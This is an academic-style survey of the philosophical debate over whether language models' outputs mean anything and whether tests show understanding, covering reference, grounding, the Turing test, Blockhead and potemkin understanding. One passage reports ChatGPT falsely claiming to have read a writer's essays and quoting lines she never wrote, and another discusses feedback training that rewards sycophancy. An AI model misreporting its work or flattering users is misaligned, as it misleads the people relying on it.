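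Bender and Koller's octopus thought experiment, from 2020, directly targets language models. Two English speakers are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns the statistical patterns in the messages, though it has never seen what they describe. It then cuts the cable and answers one of the islanders in the other's place. Its small talk is convincing, but Bender and Koller expected it to fail when the islander describes a newly invented coconut catapult and asks for comments, or asks how to use some sticks to fight off a bear.

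They defined meaning as a relation

M ⊆ E × I,

where E is the set of expressions in a language and I is the set of communicative intents, the things that speakers want to get across. To understand an expression is to recover the intent behind it. Intents concern something outside language, such as coconuts. Bender and Koller then argued that text contains only E, and that nobody can learn a relation between E and I from E alone. A model trained only on text therefore cannot learn meaning.

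Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that models often answer questions like the one about the catapult sensibly. Bender and Koller could reply that a language model has read far more than the octopus overheard, including instructions for building catapults. But their argument was partly a prediction about what such a system could not do, and that prediction has held up poorly. Coelho Mollo and Millière retell the story so that the islanders may never notice the change. Many readers will still feel that the octopus's messages mean nothing, but they can no longer cite its mistakes as the reason.

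### Words with a history

In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2023), the philosopher Mandelkern and the computational linguist Linzen reject the premise that text contains only form. Adapting an example by the philosopher Hilary Putnam, they imagine ants whose tracks in the sand happen to look like the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". The tracks are not about anyone. A student called Luke then texts the same sentence, which he has just read in a short article, his only source of information about Peano. Luke has said something false about Peano, since it was Kurt Gödel who proved this. His word "Peano" must therefore refer to Peano, even though his only substantial belief about Peano is really true of Gödel.

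Mandelkern and Linzen explain the difference between Luke and the ants by the history of the word. People used "Peano" for Peano, others learned the name from them, and it was eventually passed on to Luke. This is an externalist theory of reference, which holds that what a word refers to depends partly on facts outside the speaker's mind. Experts can also help determine what a word refers to. Many people cannot tell an elm from a beech, but if one of them points to an elm and says "This is a beech", the statement is false, because their word "beech" refers to the trees that experts call beeches.

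A model's training text has the same kind of history. If a model learns "Peano" from the article Luke read and then repeats its mistake, the model's word may refer to Peano just as Luke's does. Mandelkern and Linzen say this depends on whether the model belongs to a community that uses the name for Peano, a question they leave open. They describe Izzy, who spends his whole life in a sensory deprivation chamber, to weaken the intuition that isolation prevents reference. He communicates only through a screen that shows text and sends his replies. If he learned to write "Get me out of here!" and to discuss Peano, most people would accept that his words referred to things outside. A sceptic may suspect that we are so willing to include Izzy in the community because he is human.

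The theory is harder to apply to a machine because it involves speakers' intentions. Saul Kripke, who developed the historical account of names, held that someone who learns a name must intend to use it with the same reference as the person they learned it from. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark does not have this intention. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that any such intention must be undemanding, since small children use names successfully without being able to say anything about reference. They don't claim to know whether a language model can have even an undemanding intention.

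*Making AI Intelligible* (2024), by Cappelen and Dever, also starts from Kripke's externalism, but treats the focus on human intentions as a bias to remove. They propose that a name used by an AI system can refer to the dominant source of the information the system associates with that name. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, object that millions of people are called Muhammad. If most of the training text containing the name is about the boxer Muhammad Ali, a chatbot that tells another Muhammad his credit score might be referring to the boxer. Cappelen and Dever could probably avoid this problem by counting the conversation as part of the source, but the objection shows that training history alone will not pick out the right person.

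Names that a language model invents are a further difficulty. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald compare a model to a library or a photocopier, whose texts get their meaning from the people who wrote the originals, and the philosopher Jessica Pepp has defended a similar idea. But when Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to invent a name for a real historical figure and describe that person, it wrote about "Marion Starlight", who had a critical role in the French Revolution, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, yet the model had no earlier use of it to copy. One explanation is that GPT-4 intended to refer to him.

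Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, offer an explanation that doesn't rely on intentions. They imagine a friend who plays the same game and wants to describe the revolutionary Paul Barras, but misremembers the history and gives a description that fits Robespierre. They think the new name would still refer to Robespierre. This case is uncertain, though, because the friend could reasonably protest that they meant Barras.

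### Meaning as a place in a network

Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill reject a different premise, that relations among words cannot give them meaning. They point out that many meaningful words have no obvious referent. They also draw on conceptual-role theories, which hold that a concept's meaning depends on how it connects with other concepts in a person's thinking. For example, part of what makes a concept the concept of ice is that people use it to infer "The pond is cold" from "The pond is covered in ice". If meaning lies in such relations, text is a good place to look for it.

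The theory works best for logical words. Anyone who means "and" by a word will infer "A and B" from A together with B, and will infer each of them from "A and B". A model could learn this pattern from text. But Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that an electronic AND gate, whose output is on only when both of its inputs are on, has the same structure and might be controlling a lamp. In their view, following the pattern amounts to meaning "and" only if A and B already express something that can be true or false.

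Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore pressed another, older objection to conceptual-role theories. If every relation contributes to a word's meaning, then two people who disagree about anything connected with ice mean different things by "ice", and each adjustment to a model's weights could change the meaning of all its words. Defenders can say that similar roles are enough for communication, or that only some relations matter, but then they have to explain how similar the roles must be, or which relations matter.

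Truth conditions are harder to explain by relations among words. Putnam imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the liquid in its rivers is XYZ, a substance that looks and tastes like H₂O but is chemically different. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on both planets would have connected "water" with rain, thirst and washing in the same way. But "This is water" was true of H₂O on Earth and of XYZ on Twin Earth. So if meaning includes what makes a sentence true, it cannot consist only of relations among words. One could divide meaning into conceptual role and reference, and say that text supplies at least the role.

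### Colour names and colour codes

The colour experiment with GPT-3 that Goldstein and Levinstein cite comes from a 2022 study by Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick, which tested how much of a domain's structure a model can learn from text. Computers represent a colour as three numbers from 0 to 255, for the amounts of red, green and blue light, so pure red is [255, 0, 0]. Coelho Mollo and Millière report that GPT-3 did well at giving the codes for colours that were not among its examples.

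GPT-3 might have remembered the codes, since many web pages list them. One way to exclude this is to rotate the whole set of colours. If R is a rotation, then for any two colour codes a and b,

‖Ra − Rb‖ = ‖a − b‖,

so the distances between colours stay the same while the codes change. For instance, moving each of the three numbers one place to the right, and the last one to the front, turns red's code into [0, 255, 0], the usual code for green. A model that sees a few rotated examples and then gives the right rotated codes for other colours must be using relations among the colours, because no web page lists those answers. Patel and Pavlick also tested directions in small grids made of text characters, and there GPT-3, unlike the smaller models, could generalise even when they rotated the grid.

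A person blind from birth could in principle pass such a test, having learned that orange lies between red and yellow without ever seeing them. So success is evidence that a model has learned how colours are related, but not that it has anything like the experience of seeing them. Separately, if a model can fit its colour words to the rotated codes as easily as to the real ones, the relations it has learned do not determine which colour "red" stands for, and something else must, such as the history of the word.

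GPT-3 is now an old model, and later studies have looked at structure more broadly. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe one from 2023 in which Li, Kementchedjhieva and Søgaard compared 12 language models trained only on text with 14 vision models trained only on images. The study found that a linear transformation could map one kind of model's vectors onto the other's, and that the match improved as the models got larger. In another study, Merullo and colleagues trained a linear map from a vision model into a language model, and this map alone often let the language model write accurate image captions. Søgaard takes such results as evidence for what he calls weak referential semantics, a connection between a model's words and some other representation of the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière think that matching structures can contribute to reference but cannot establish it alone, because such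 matches are too easy to find.

### Training for accuracy

Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that words need a connection to the world to mean anything, but argue that training can provide one. They call this connection referential grounding and distinguish it from other things researchers call grounding, such as links between words and sensory representations, links among words, and the common ground people establish in conversation.

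To show that sensory data would not be enough, they imagine a brain implant that records everything a person perceives and does. Engineers collect lifelong recordings from millions of people and train a network to predict the next few seconds. Its representation of "football" would be closely linked to the sight of a pitch and the movements of kicking. But like a language model, the network would have learned only from records of what other people perceived and did. If we doubt that a language model's states are about footballs, we should also ask what would make this network's states about them.

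They answer by applying selection-based theories like Millikan's to language models. On this view, an internal state refers to a thing if training selected it for carrying information about that thing. Text carries information about the world because people who live in the world wrote it. The connection is indirect, but so is most people's connection with enriched uranium, which they know only from what others have said or written.

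Selection is harder to show, because pretraining rewards a model for predicting text. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore rely mainly on later training that rewards factual accuracy. If an internal state survives this training because it helps the model give true answers about Madrid, it has the function of carrying information about Madrid. When the state leads to a false answer, it misrepresents the city. In a 2026 blog post with the same title as their paper, *The Vector Grounding Problem*, they argue more tentatively that prediction alone may sometimes be enough. A model that learns to predict legal moves in a board game may develop states that track the board because tracking it helps the model predict the next move.

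The main weakness of the argument is that people decide which answers to reward. Raters can be wrong, as Williams's example of an unnoticed change of capital illustrated, and they can also like an answer for reasons other than its accuracy. Stone and Stojnić cite research by Sharma and colleagues in which people often preferred a response that supported a user's mistake to one that corrected it. Training of this kind may select states for carrying information about what people want to hear. Programming tasks avoid this problem because whether a program passes its tests doesn't depend on what people prefer. But success on those tasks connects a model's states with the behaviour of programs, and it is less clear that it connects the model's use of "Madrid" with the city.

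Coelho Mollo and Millière think that a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for reference. A language model that sends commands to a separate system controlling a robot is no closer to referring to things merely because the robot moves. They are more interested in recent robot models whose training connects perception and action with success, such as Google's Gemini Robotics. They also suggest that a model's states could have content that does not match any human concept, because its training rewards different things from those that mattered in human evolution and learning. In *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, Cojocariu (2026) agrees that referential grounding is the kind that matters, but holds that the problem remains unsolved.

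One reader of the blog post objected that engineers also tune simple automatic controllers, like those that keep a machine at a steady speed, so that their internal states guide successful behaviour. If reference requires only selection for success, such a controller's states might refer to the speed. This would be a serious objection to a theory of understanding, but Coelho Mollo and Millière say that a system can have states with content without understanding language or having a mind. They could therefore accept that a controller's states have very simple content.

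### Are the outputs meaningless?

The philosophers Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that a language model's sentences have any meaning of their own. They argue that an expression has a literal meaning on a given occasion only if whoever produces it has suitable intentions, and that language models cannot have such intentions.

To support the claim about intentions, Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine that Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for a flying animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment, so they naturally take her to be talking about that, and on their interpretation the sentence is true. Yet most people would probably judge that what she said was false, because she meant the animal. Hattiangadi and Schoubye see the same dependence on intention in "Malik is quite tall", which can be true of a five-year-old boy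 who is 130 centimetres tall if the speaker means tall for his age. More generally, they argue, any string of letters could mean many things in different possible languages, so the speaker must somehow pick out one set of conventions, even if only implicitly.

Stone and Stojnić, a computer scientist and a philosopher, answer this position by setting out three claims that cannot all be true:

- Chatbots' outputs are meaningful.
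- Outputs are meaningful only if whoever produces them has communicative intentions.
- Chatbots have no communicative intentions.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that chatbots' outputs are meaningful. In a 2025 book manuscript, Cappelen and Dever hold that chatbots have intentions and that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent. Stone and Stojnić think meaning doesn't require intentions, even for people.

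They start with slips of the tongue. Someone who means to say that cats belong to the family Felidae may accidentally say "Rats belong to the family Felidae." The sentence is false, not meaningless, although the speaker never intended to use the word "rats". In another case, a doctor accidentally sends a nurse a message meant for his child: "Don't forget the test at 4pm." If the nurse then tests a patient at four, the nurse can fairly claim to have followed the doctor's instructions.

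According to Stone and Stojnić, which word a person produces depends on which entry their language system selected from its store of words, and the word's history and conventions give it its meaning. This can also explain the case of Sita, whose language system presumably selected the word for the animal. Hattiangadi and Schoubye may therefore be right about her, but that wouldn't show that intentions are necessary.

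Slips do not settle the matter, though. Someone who thinks meaning depends on intentions can say that a person who makes a slip still intends to speak English, and that this general intention gives the accidental word its meaning, whereas a chatbot may lack even a general intention. Stone and Stojnić reply by comparing chatbots to chess programs, whose outputs count as chess moves because programmers built them to produce moves that follow the rules. They also argue that rules of language determine what pronouns refer to. In "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her", they say, listeners take "her" as a mistaken reference to Reagan, even if the speaker explains that he meant Thatcher. This evidence is fragile, since by their own account stressing "her" makes the reference to Thatcher acceptable.

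Hattiangadi and Schoubye's case against intentions in language models has a technical weakness. They argue that a model encodes "bat" in the same vector whichever meaning is relevant, so its internal states cannot determine which one it is using. That is true of the vector the model looks up at the start, but Stone and Stojnić cite evidence that the vectors in later layers distinguish the senses of ambiguous words. Hattiangadi and Schoubye also argue that a transformer has no information about whether its vectors encode language, proteins or the activity of a fish's brain. But a neuron's electrical pulses don't show whether they began in the eye or the ear either, and people still have intentions. A better argument for their view would be that a model could distinguish two senses of "bat" without intending to tell somebody about an animal.

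Both sides can explain why chatbots are useful and why people complain about them. In 2025 the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. It replied that it had read every word, and it quoted lines she had never written. Stone and Stojnić say that we can call these replies false only because the replies have their ordinary meanings. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would say that the text has what they call ersatz meaning, because readers treat it as if a competent English speaker had produced it. The replies are false on that interpretation too. It is simpler to say that the sentences themselves were false, and the evidence from slips gives this view some independent support.

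One can accept this without believing that ChatGPT understood Guinzburg. Stone and Stojnić describe a much simpler program that finds relevant passages and joins them with mechanical paraphrases. They stipulate that the program is mindless, but its sentences would be just as meaningful by their criteria.

### Sixteen possible positions

Søgaard, a computer scientist, sorts positions in the debate by their answers to four yes-or-no questions. Do language models have inferential semantics, which consists of relations among pieces of text? Do their words refer to things because of the models' internal structure? Do their words refer because of outside causes, such as the history of the training text? Do words refer through outside causes only in chatbots that have learned from human feedback? There are 16 possible combinations of answers, or 12 if the last two answers can't both be yes. Søgaard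 finds defenders for only five and adds a sixth.

| Position | Relations among words | Reference through internal structure | Reference through outside causes | Defenders, according to Søgaard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax only | No | No | No | Searle; Bender and Koller |
| Relations only | Yes | No | No | Piantadosi and Hill |
| Structure | Yes | Yes | No | Pavlick |
| History | Yes | No | Yes | Mandelkern and Linzen; Lederman and Mahowald |
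| Chatbots only | Yes | No | Only after feedback | Coelho Mollo and Millière |
| Combined | Yes | Yes | Yes | Søgaard |

Some people fit their rows in the table better than others. Mandelkern and Linzen count Pavlick among the researchers closest to their view, and Coelho Mollo and Millière now allow that some models may achieve reference without feedback. Søgaard suspects that people who say "syntax only" would accept "relations only" if questioned further, because models draw too many correct inferences about unfamiliar text to have memorised them all. But Hattiangadi and Schoubye do hold the "syntax only" view, since they deny that even a model's "and" means anything.

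Søgaard argues against the view that only chatbots refer by imagining a model that already performs so well that training on feedback changes none of its weights. The model before this training and the chatbot after it would be identical, yet on this view only the chatbot's words would refer. If people then copied both files, only some of the copies would have semantics. Søgaard finds this absurd, but any theory that makes reference depend on history has such consequences, as the randomly produced copy of a model's weights showed. The combined position also takes outside causes into account, so it may face the same difficulty for proper names, which Søgaard thinks get their reference mainly through chains of communication.

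He objects that the history view makes understanding too easy. A model that had learned nothing from its training text except that capital letters often follow full stops would still be causally connected to everything the text was about. This would be a strong objection to the claim that such a connection is enough for understanding, but Mandelkern and Linzen say only that the connection may allow a model's words to refer, if the model belongs to the right community. Søgaard's grid does not separate these claims, because he uses "having semantics" to cover producing meaningful words, having internal states with content, and understanding. Stone and Stojnić would accept that models produce meaningful words and leave the other two questions open. Luke's message about Peano shows why the difference matters, since his word refers to Peano although he understands almost nothing about Peano or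 the proof.

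## What can be learned from a model's answers

People usually talk to someone to find out whether they understand. René Descartes thought conversation would also distinguish any machine from a person, because no machine could respond meaningfully to everything people said to it. Millière and Buckner point out that language models appear to challenge this claim.

### The Turing test

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?", which he found too vague, with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to decide which is the person. If interrogators can't reliably tell, the machine passes. We credit other people with thinking because of what they say and do, and Turing saw no good reason to demand more of a machine. He predicted that by about 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70%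 chance of identifying the person correctly after five minutes of questioning. This was a forecast, though people often treat it as the standard for passing the test.

Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran Turing's imitation game with 126 undergraduates and 158 people recruited online. Each interrogator had five minutes to message a person and an AI system side by side. The main systems were OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1. In some games, Jones and Bergen told the model little more than to convince the interrogator it was human. In others, they also gave it the persona of an introverted 19-year-old who used slang, wrote very short replies and didn't know much about the world. For comparison, they included an older model, GPT-4o, and ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows simple rules.

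| System | Games in which interrogators took it for the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% |
| ELIZA | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% |

Over 1,023 games, GPT-4.5 with the persona convinced interrogators that it was human more often than the people it was competing with did. But these results are a poor measure of understanding. The persona doubled GPT-4.5's success rate without changing its weights, partly by making it seem to know less, which is no reason to think the model understood English better. GPT-4o did no better than ELIZA, although unlike ELIZA it could translate and write programs.

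The interrogators mostly made small talk. They tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12% of games, and they most often explained their verdicts by citing style. Jones and Bergen conclude that the game measures how humanlike a system seems, not how intelligent it is. They doubt that simple tricks could explain the results, since the model had to seem more human than a particular real person each time. That is a fair point about humanlikeness, but a five-minute chat about someone's day gives even the real person little chance to show understanding. Jones and Bergen suggest longer games and expert interrogators, which would make the test harder.

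### Blockhead

Ned Block argued in 1981 that even a perfect performance would not prove that a machine was intelligent. His argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Only a finite number of different conversations can take place in a fixed time, because people can type only so fast.
2. In principle, a "very large and clever team" could write down a sensible reply for every point in every one of them.
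3. A machine that looked up its replies in this table could pass any Turing test of that length.
4. Such a machine would not be intelligent. It would only pass on the intelligence of the team.
5. So passing the test does not guarantee intelligence, which depends partly on how a system produces its answers.

Philosophers call the machine Blockhead, and most of them agree that it would not be intelligent, according to Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*. But nobody could build it. If an interrogator can choose among N messages at each of k turns, the table needs

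N + N² + … + Nᵏ

replies. With only 1,000 possible messages and ten turns, that is more than 10³⁰. Block could accept this, because he claimed only that the machine was possible in principle. It does limit what follows from his argument, though. Behaviour might still be excellent evidence of intelligence, because in practice nothing could pass a long and searching test by looking up the answers.

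The same arithmetic shows that a language model cannot be a Blockhead. A model with a trillion 16-bit weights takes up about 1.6 × 10¹³ bits, far too few to store a table of that size. Yet it gives fitting replies to messages that nobody has written before, and its replies are often new too.

Models can still memorise a great deal. Millière and Buckner cite experiments in which neural networks learned huge sets of randomly assigned labels, where there was no rule to discover. They recommend treating Blockhead-style retrieval as the null hypothesis, which researchers must rule out before crediting a model with anything better. Psychologists who study animals have long followed a similar rule, known as Morgan's Canon. But even a system that does not copy its answers may arrive at them in a way that has little to do with understanding.

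### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Computer scientists learned from their own tests that a high score may not show how a model reaches its answers. In 2019 Tom McCoy, Ellie Pavlick and Tal Linzen published *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, a study of how models judge whether one sentence follows from another. They suspected that models had learned to answer yes whenever the first sentence contained all the words of the second. This shortcut works on most of the usual examples, so a model could score well on them whether or not it used the shortcut.

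McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen wrote pairs of sentences in which the first contains every word of the second but doesn't imply it. For example, "The judge was thanked by the lawyer" doesn't imply "The judge thanked the lawyer." BERT, one of the best models of the time, had done well on the standard test but usually answered that the first sentence in these pairs implied the second. They named the new test HANS, partly after Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioners' unconscious movements. When they added similar sentences to the training data, the models mostly learned to get them right. BERT could evidently learn the distinction, but its original training had rarely required it.

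Current models easily handle the kind of sentence that BERT got wrong, so BERT's mistakes aren't evidence about them. But the method is still useful. A researcher thinks of a shortcut that would explain a model's success, then looks for cases where the shortcut and real understanding would lead to different answers.

Researchers have since found shortcuts in visual puzzles. In the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which François Chollet published in 2019, a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) compares the rules that people and models gave for such puzzles. About 5% of people's rules and 17% of models' rules were correct but not what the puzzle's designer had intended. Models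 mentioned objects less often in their unintended rules than in their other rules, but people did not, so people and models were probably taking different kinds of shortcut. A few examples often fit several rules, so an unintended rule is not necessarily worse. But a model that finds such rules more often than people do will sometimes go wrong where people would not.

The names of tests can also mislead. If "reasoning" and "knowledge" tests measured different things, two reasoning tests should rank models more similarly than a reasoning test and a knowledge test do. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) examines 56 benchmarks and finds that, except for summarisation, tests with different labels often rank models as similarly as tests with the same label. The labels may mean little, or newer and larger models may be better at nearly everything, so that even tests of different abilities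 could produce similar rankings. Either way, we may learn no more from a high score on a test of "understanding" than from a high score on a test of something else.

### Potemkin understanding

Exams work for people because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks that the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a teacher needs only a few questions to discover the mistake. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, express this idea mathematically. Let X be all the pieces of text relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions and examples. An interpretation of the concept is a function f that labels each member of X as valid (1) or invalid (0), and f* is the correct interpretation. If F is the set of interpretations that people might have,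 a keystone is a minimal set S of questions such that

if f ∈ F and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*.

A person who answers every keystone question correctly has therefore understood the concept. We can conclude the same about a model only if models cannot misunderstand the concept in ways that people never do. A model that answers every keystone question correctly but still misunderstands the concept has "potemkin understanding", named after the fake villages that Grigory Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great.

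Mancoridis and colleagues used definitions as keystones, asking seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and DeepSeek-R1, to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined 94.2% of them correctly. The researchers then tested whether the models could use the concepts they had defined correctly. When deciding whether something was an example of the concept, the models were wrong about 28% of the time. The published rate for this task is 0.55 because the researchers doubled it so that guessing would score 1. The models also failed 40% of the time when producing an example that met certain conditions, and 40% of the time when editing one.

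In another experiment, they asked each model to produce an example or a non-example of a concept, then separately asked the same model which it was. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time, while o3-mini, a model trained to reason step by step before answering, did so less than 2% of the time. A model that consistently used a wrong definition would not contradict itself this way, so at least some of GPT-4o's mistakes came from inconsistency.

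*Let's look at another "LLMs lack true understanding" paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that people often memorise definitions they can't apply, and that the study did not test any people for comparison. The first objection is clearly right. The student who could recite Euclid's proof but not use it had much the same problem. But the post also guesses that people would make fewer mistakes than the models did. It understates the models' mistakes, because it halves the figures for all three tasks when Mancoridis and colleagues had doubled only the first. The researchers also tried a stricter keystone, which required a model to classify several examples correctly as well as define the concept. Models that passed it did only modestly better on further examples.

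Some of the failures may instead have come from how the model receives text. The software that prepares text for GPT-4 splits "metaphysics" into "met", "aph" and "ysics", as Millière and Buckner mention, so a model has no direct access to how a word sounds or how many syllables it has. A poet born deaf might understand what rhyme is and still misjudge whether two words rhyme. But lacking access to sound wouldn't explain mistakes about game theory.

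No one seems to have repeated the study with models from 2026. *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) comes closest, applying the idea to ARC puzzles. Besides solving each puzzle in the usual way, the models had to write a program for its rule, judge whether other pairs of grids followed it, make a new pair, repair a faulty one, and work backwards from a second grid to a possible first one. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and two Chinese models solved between 63% and 89% of the 400 puzzles in the usual way, but passed all five extra tasks for only 21% to 58% of them, and for only 1% to 8% of 50 newly written puzzles.

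Part of this drop is simple arithmetic. A model that passed each task 90% of the time, independently of the others, would pass all five only

0.9⁵ ≈ 59%

of the time. To see whether variety mattered as well, Beger and colleagues took 20 puzzles for which GPT-5.4 had passed every task and tested it again. Giving it each of the five tasks once exposed a failure in 25.5% of trials, compared with 20.2% when they repeated a single task five times. Different tasks do reveal more, but most of these failures look like ordinary unreliability, not a rule that the model could use in one way and not in another.

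Beger and colleagues also report that when a model had written a correct program for a rule but got another task wrong, its wrong answer agreed with the program only 21% of the time. Such low agreement is unsurprising, because a correct program will almost always disagree with a wrong answer. A more informative comparison would be how often models with a correct program get another task wrong and how often people do, but nobody gave people the five extra tasks. Most of the models also ran with settings that limited how long they reasoned, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released stronger models since.

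*ConceptARC at Scale* (2026) also found inconsistency. It tested models with publicly downloadable weights on puzzles built around 16 concepts. Models often found a rule but did not apply it correctly to every grid. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, was right 63% of the time. The stronger models did well with concepts such as "above and below" but worse when they had to compare objects. When a person occasionally misapplies a rule, we might blame tiredness or distraction. Those don't explain a model's mistakes, so frequent failures make it more reasonable to doubt that the model has fully grasped the rule. But its partial success also counts against saying that it has grasped nothing.

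### How quickly the evidence changes

Arguments based on what models cannot do often go out of date quickly. The original ARC puzzles, which require working out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples, were hard for the best models for several years. Models trained to reason step by step now do so well on them that researchers have released harder sets, as Beger and colleagues describe. Anyone who took the early scores to show that language models cannot work out such rules has had to withdraw or revise the argument. OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly trained some of their models on the public puzzles, so a critic can still discount part of the improvement.

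A model's score also depends on how researchers run the test, which is another reason to distinguish performance from competence. If a model does much better with one setup than with another, the worse setup may have hidden some of the model's ability, or the better one may have added to it. A setup that only lets a model keep notes is like pencil and paper for a person, but if the setup contains hints about how to solve the puzzles, some of the credit belongs to whoever wrote it.

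A model's proof of a new theorem is stronger evidence against shortcuts, because a shortcut like matching words between sentences could not produce a long argument in which every step is valid. Anyone who holds that models succeed only on problems similar to their training examples would have to explain how the solution to an open problem is similar to those examples. The model may have found the solution by combining known techniques in a new way, as mathematicians often do.

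### Whether behaviour is enough

Some philosophers think behaviour of the right kind settles whether a system has a mind. Daniel Dennett described three ways to predict what a chess computer will do. We could work out the physics of its circuits, study its program, or assume it wants to win, knows the rules and will choose a good move. He called the third method the intentional stance. Dennett thought that if this method reliably predicts what a system will do in a wide range of situations, the system has beliefs and desires, and there is no deeper fact about whether it *really* has them.

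Programmers take this stance towards language models every day. When a model repairing a program has just received an error message, they assume that it knows about the error and wants to fix it, so they expect it to look for the line that caused the error. This prediction is usually right, and nobody could make it by calculating with the model's billions of weights.

One objection to the intentional stance is that it also works for a thermostat. We could say the thermostat turns on the heating because it believes the room is cold. Dennett was willing to call this a very simple case of belief. He could add that calling it belief gains us little, because we can predict a thermostat just as easily from its design. Blockhead is a harder case, since we could predict its replies by treating it as an intelligent person. Dennett's followers can answer that no such machine could exist, but that won't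 satisfy someone who thinks the thought experiment shows what intelligence is. Anyone persuaded by Searle's Chinese room will also deny that good answers are enough to show understanding.

The Turing test suggests another problem for Dennett's view. An interrogator who took GPT-4.5 for a shy teenager could probably have predicted its next reply quite well by assuming that it had a teenager's beliefs and interests, even though it was not a teenager. Dennett's view can deal with this if we consider more of the model's behaviour, because the best overall interpretation is then that it was playing a part, like an actor. So a few minutes of successful prediction are not enough to show that a model has the beliefs we attribute to it. Dennett called systems that imitate people "counterfeit people", a phrase Jones and Bergen take up, and he worried that they would damage trust between real people.

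Cappelen and Dever's 2025 manuscript, *Going Whole Hog*, also begins with behaviour, but treats it as evidence of a mind and not as what having a mind consists in. It argues that ordinary descriptions of ChatGPT, such as that it answers questions and makes suggestions, are literally true. It also argues that mental capacities come in networks, so having one implies having others. On this view, something that answers questions knows things, something that knows things has beliefs, and something that acts has intentions. Cappelen and Dever conclude that ChatGPT understands. They reply to examples of its mistakes by pointing out that people make similar ones, and they leave consciousness out of the argument.

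A critic can question the first step, because a pocket calculator also answers questions in some sense, and few people think it has beliefs. Cappelen and Dever can reply that a calculator does almost nothing else that we would expect of something with beliefs. The steps from one capacity to the next are more doubtful. People who can explain a concept clearly can usually apply it, but the work on potemkin understanding suggests that these abilities were less closely connected in the models of 2025 than they are in people. Researchers would therefore have to test each connection in models rather than assume it. If the connections hold in newer models, Cappelen and Dever's argument will be much stronger.

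### Whether the standards move

People who believe that models understand often accuse sceptics of raising their standards once a model has met them. In a small study, *Can Intelligent User Interfaces Engage in Philosophical Discussions?*, Meng, Ye and colleagues (2025) tracked the standards of 16 philosophy scholars and students by interviewing them every year from 2023 to 2025. They asked the participants for questions that would distinguish a philosopher from a machine. Eleven philosophy professors each answered one question, and a language model answered them all. The participants then rated the answers from 1 to 5 without knowing who had written them. They used a scheme they had designed themselves, which covered accuracy, clarity, coherence, rigour, depth and originality.

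| Year | Model | Model's average | Professors' average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-3.5 | 2.85 | 3.45 |
| 2024 | GPT-4 | 3.75 | 3.82 |
| 2025 | GPT-4.5 | 4.35 | 3.91 |

In 2025 the model scored higher in all six categories, including depth (4.1 against 3.7) and originality (3.8 against 3.6). In the interviews, however, the participants became more convinced that models could not really do philosophy. In 2023, one dismissed ChatGPT as "a sophisticated parrot". By 2024 most used such systems as assistants, and in 2025 they argued that a model lacks the lived experience from which philosophical problems arise. One professor doubted that a model could feel cut off from things as they are in themselves, as people do when life frustrates them.

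The study is too small to show what philosophers in general think. More than half of the participants were students when it began, and a few missed later rounds. Meng and colleagues report averages but don't test whether the differences could be due to chance, which matters most for the narrow gap in originality. Participants received 40 yuan a year, about six US dollars, so the professors may not have put much effort into their answers.

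In *A Failure of Expectation Calibration*, a report on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, Weinberg (2026) quotes the version of the study published in 2026, which describes the participants as having "sharpened the boundaries" around what they regarded as genuinely philosophical thinking while failing to update their beliefs as the models improved. Weinberg suspects that two interpretations are both partly true: a cynical one, that the participants were defensively moving the goalposts, and a kinder one, that the models had made them think harder about what philosophy is.

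Critics who reject a test they once accepted are moving the standard if their only reason is that a machine has passed, but they are clarifying it if they can say what the old test failed to measure and would apply the new one to people too. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen clarified the standard by identifying a specific shortcut and writing sentences that exposed it. Block and Searle published their arguments decades before any machine could hold a convincing conversation, so they cannot have invented them to avoid admitting that one had passed.

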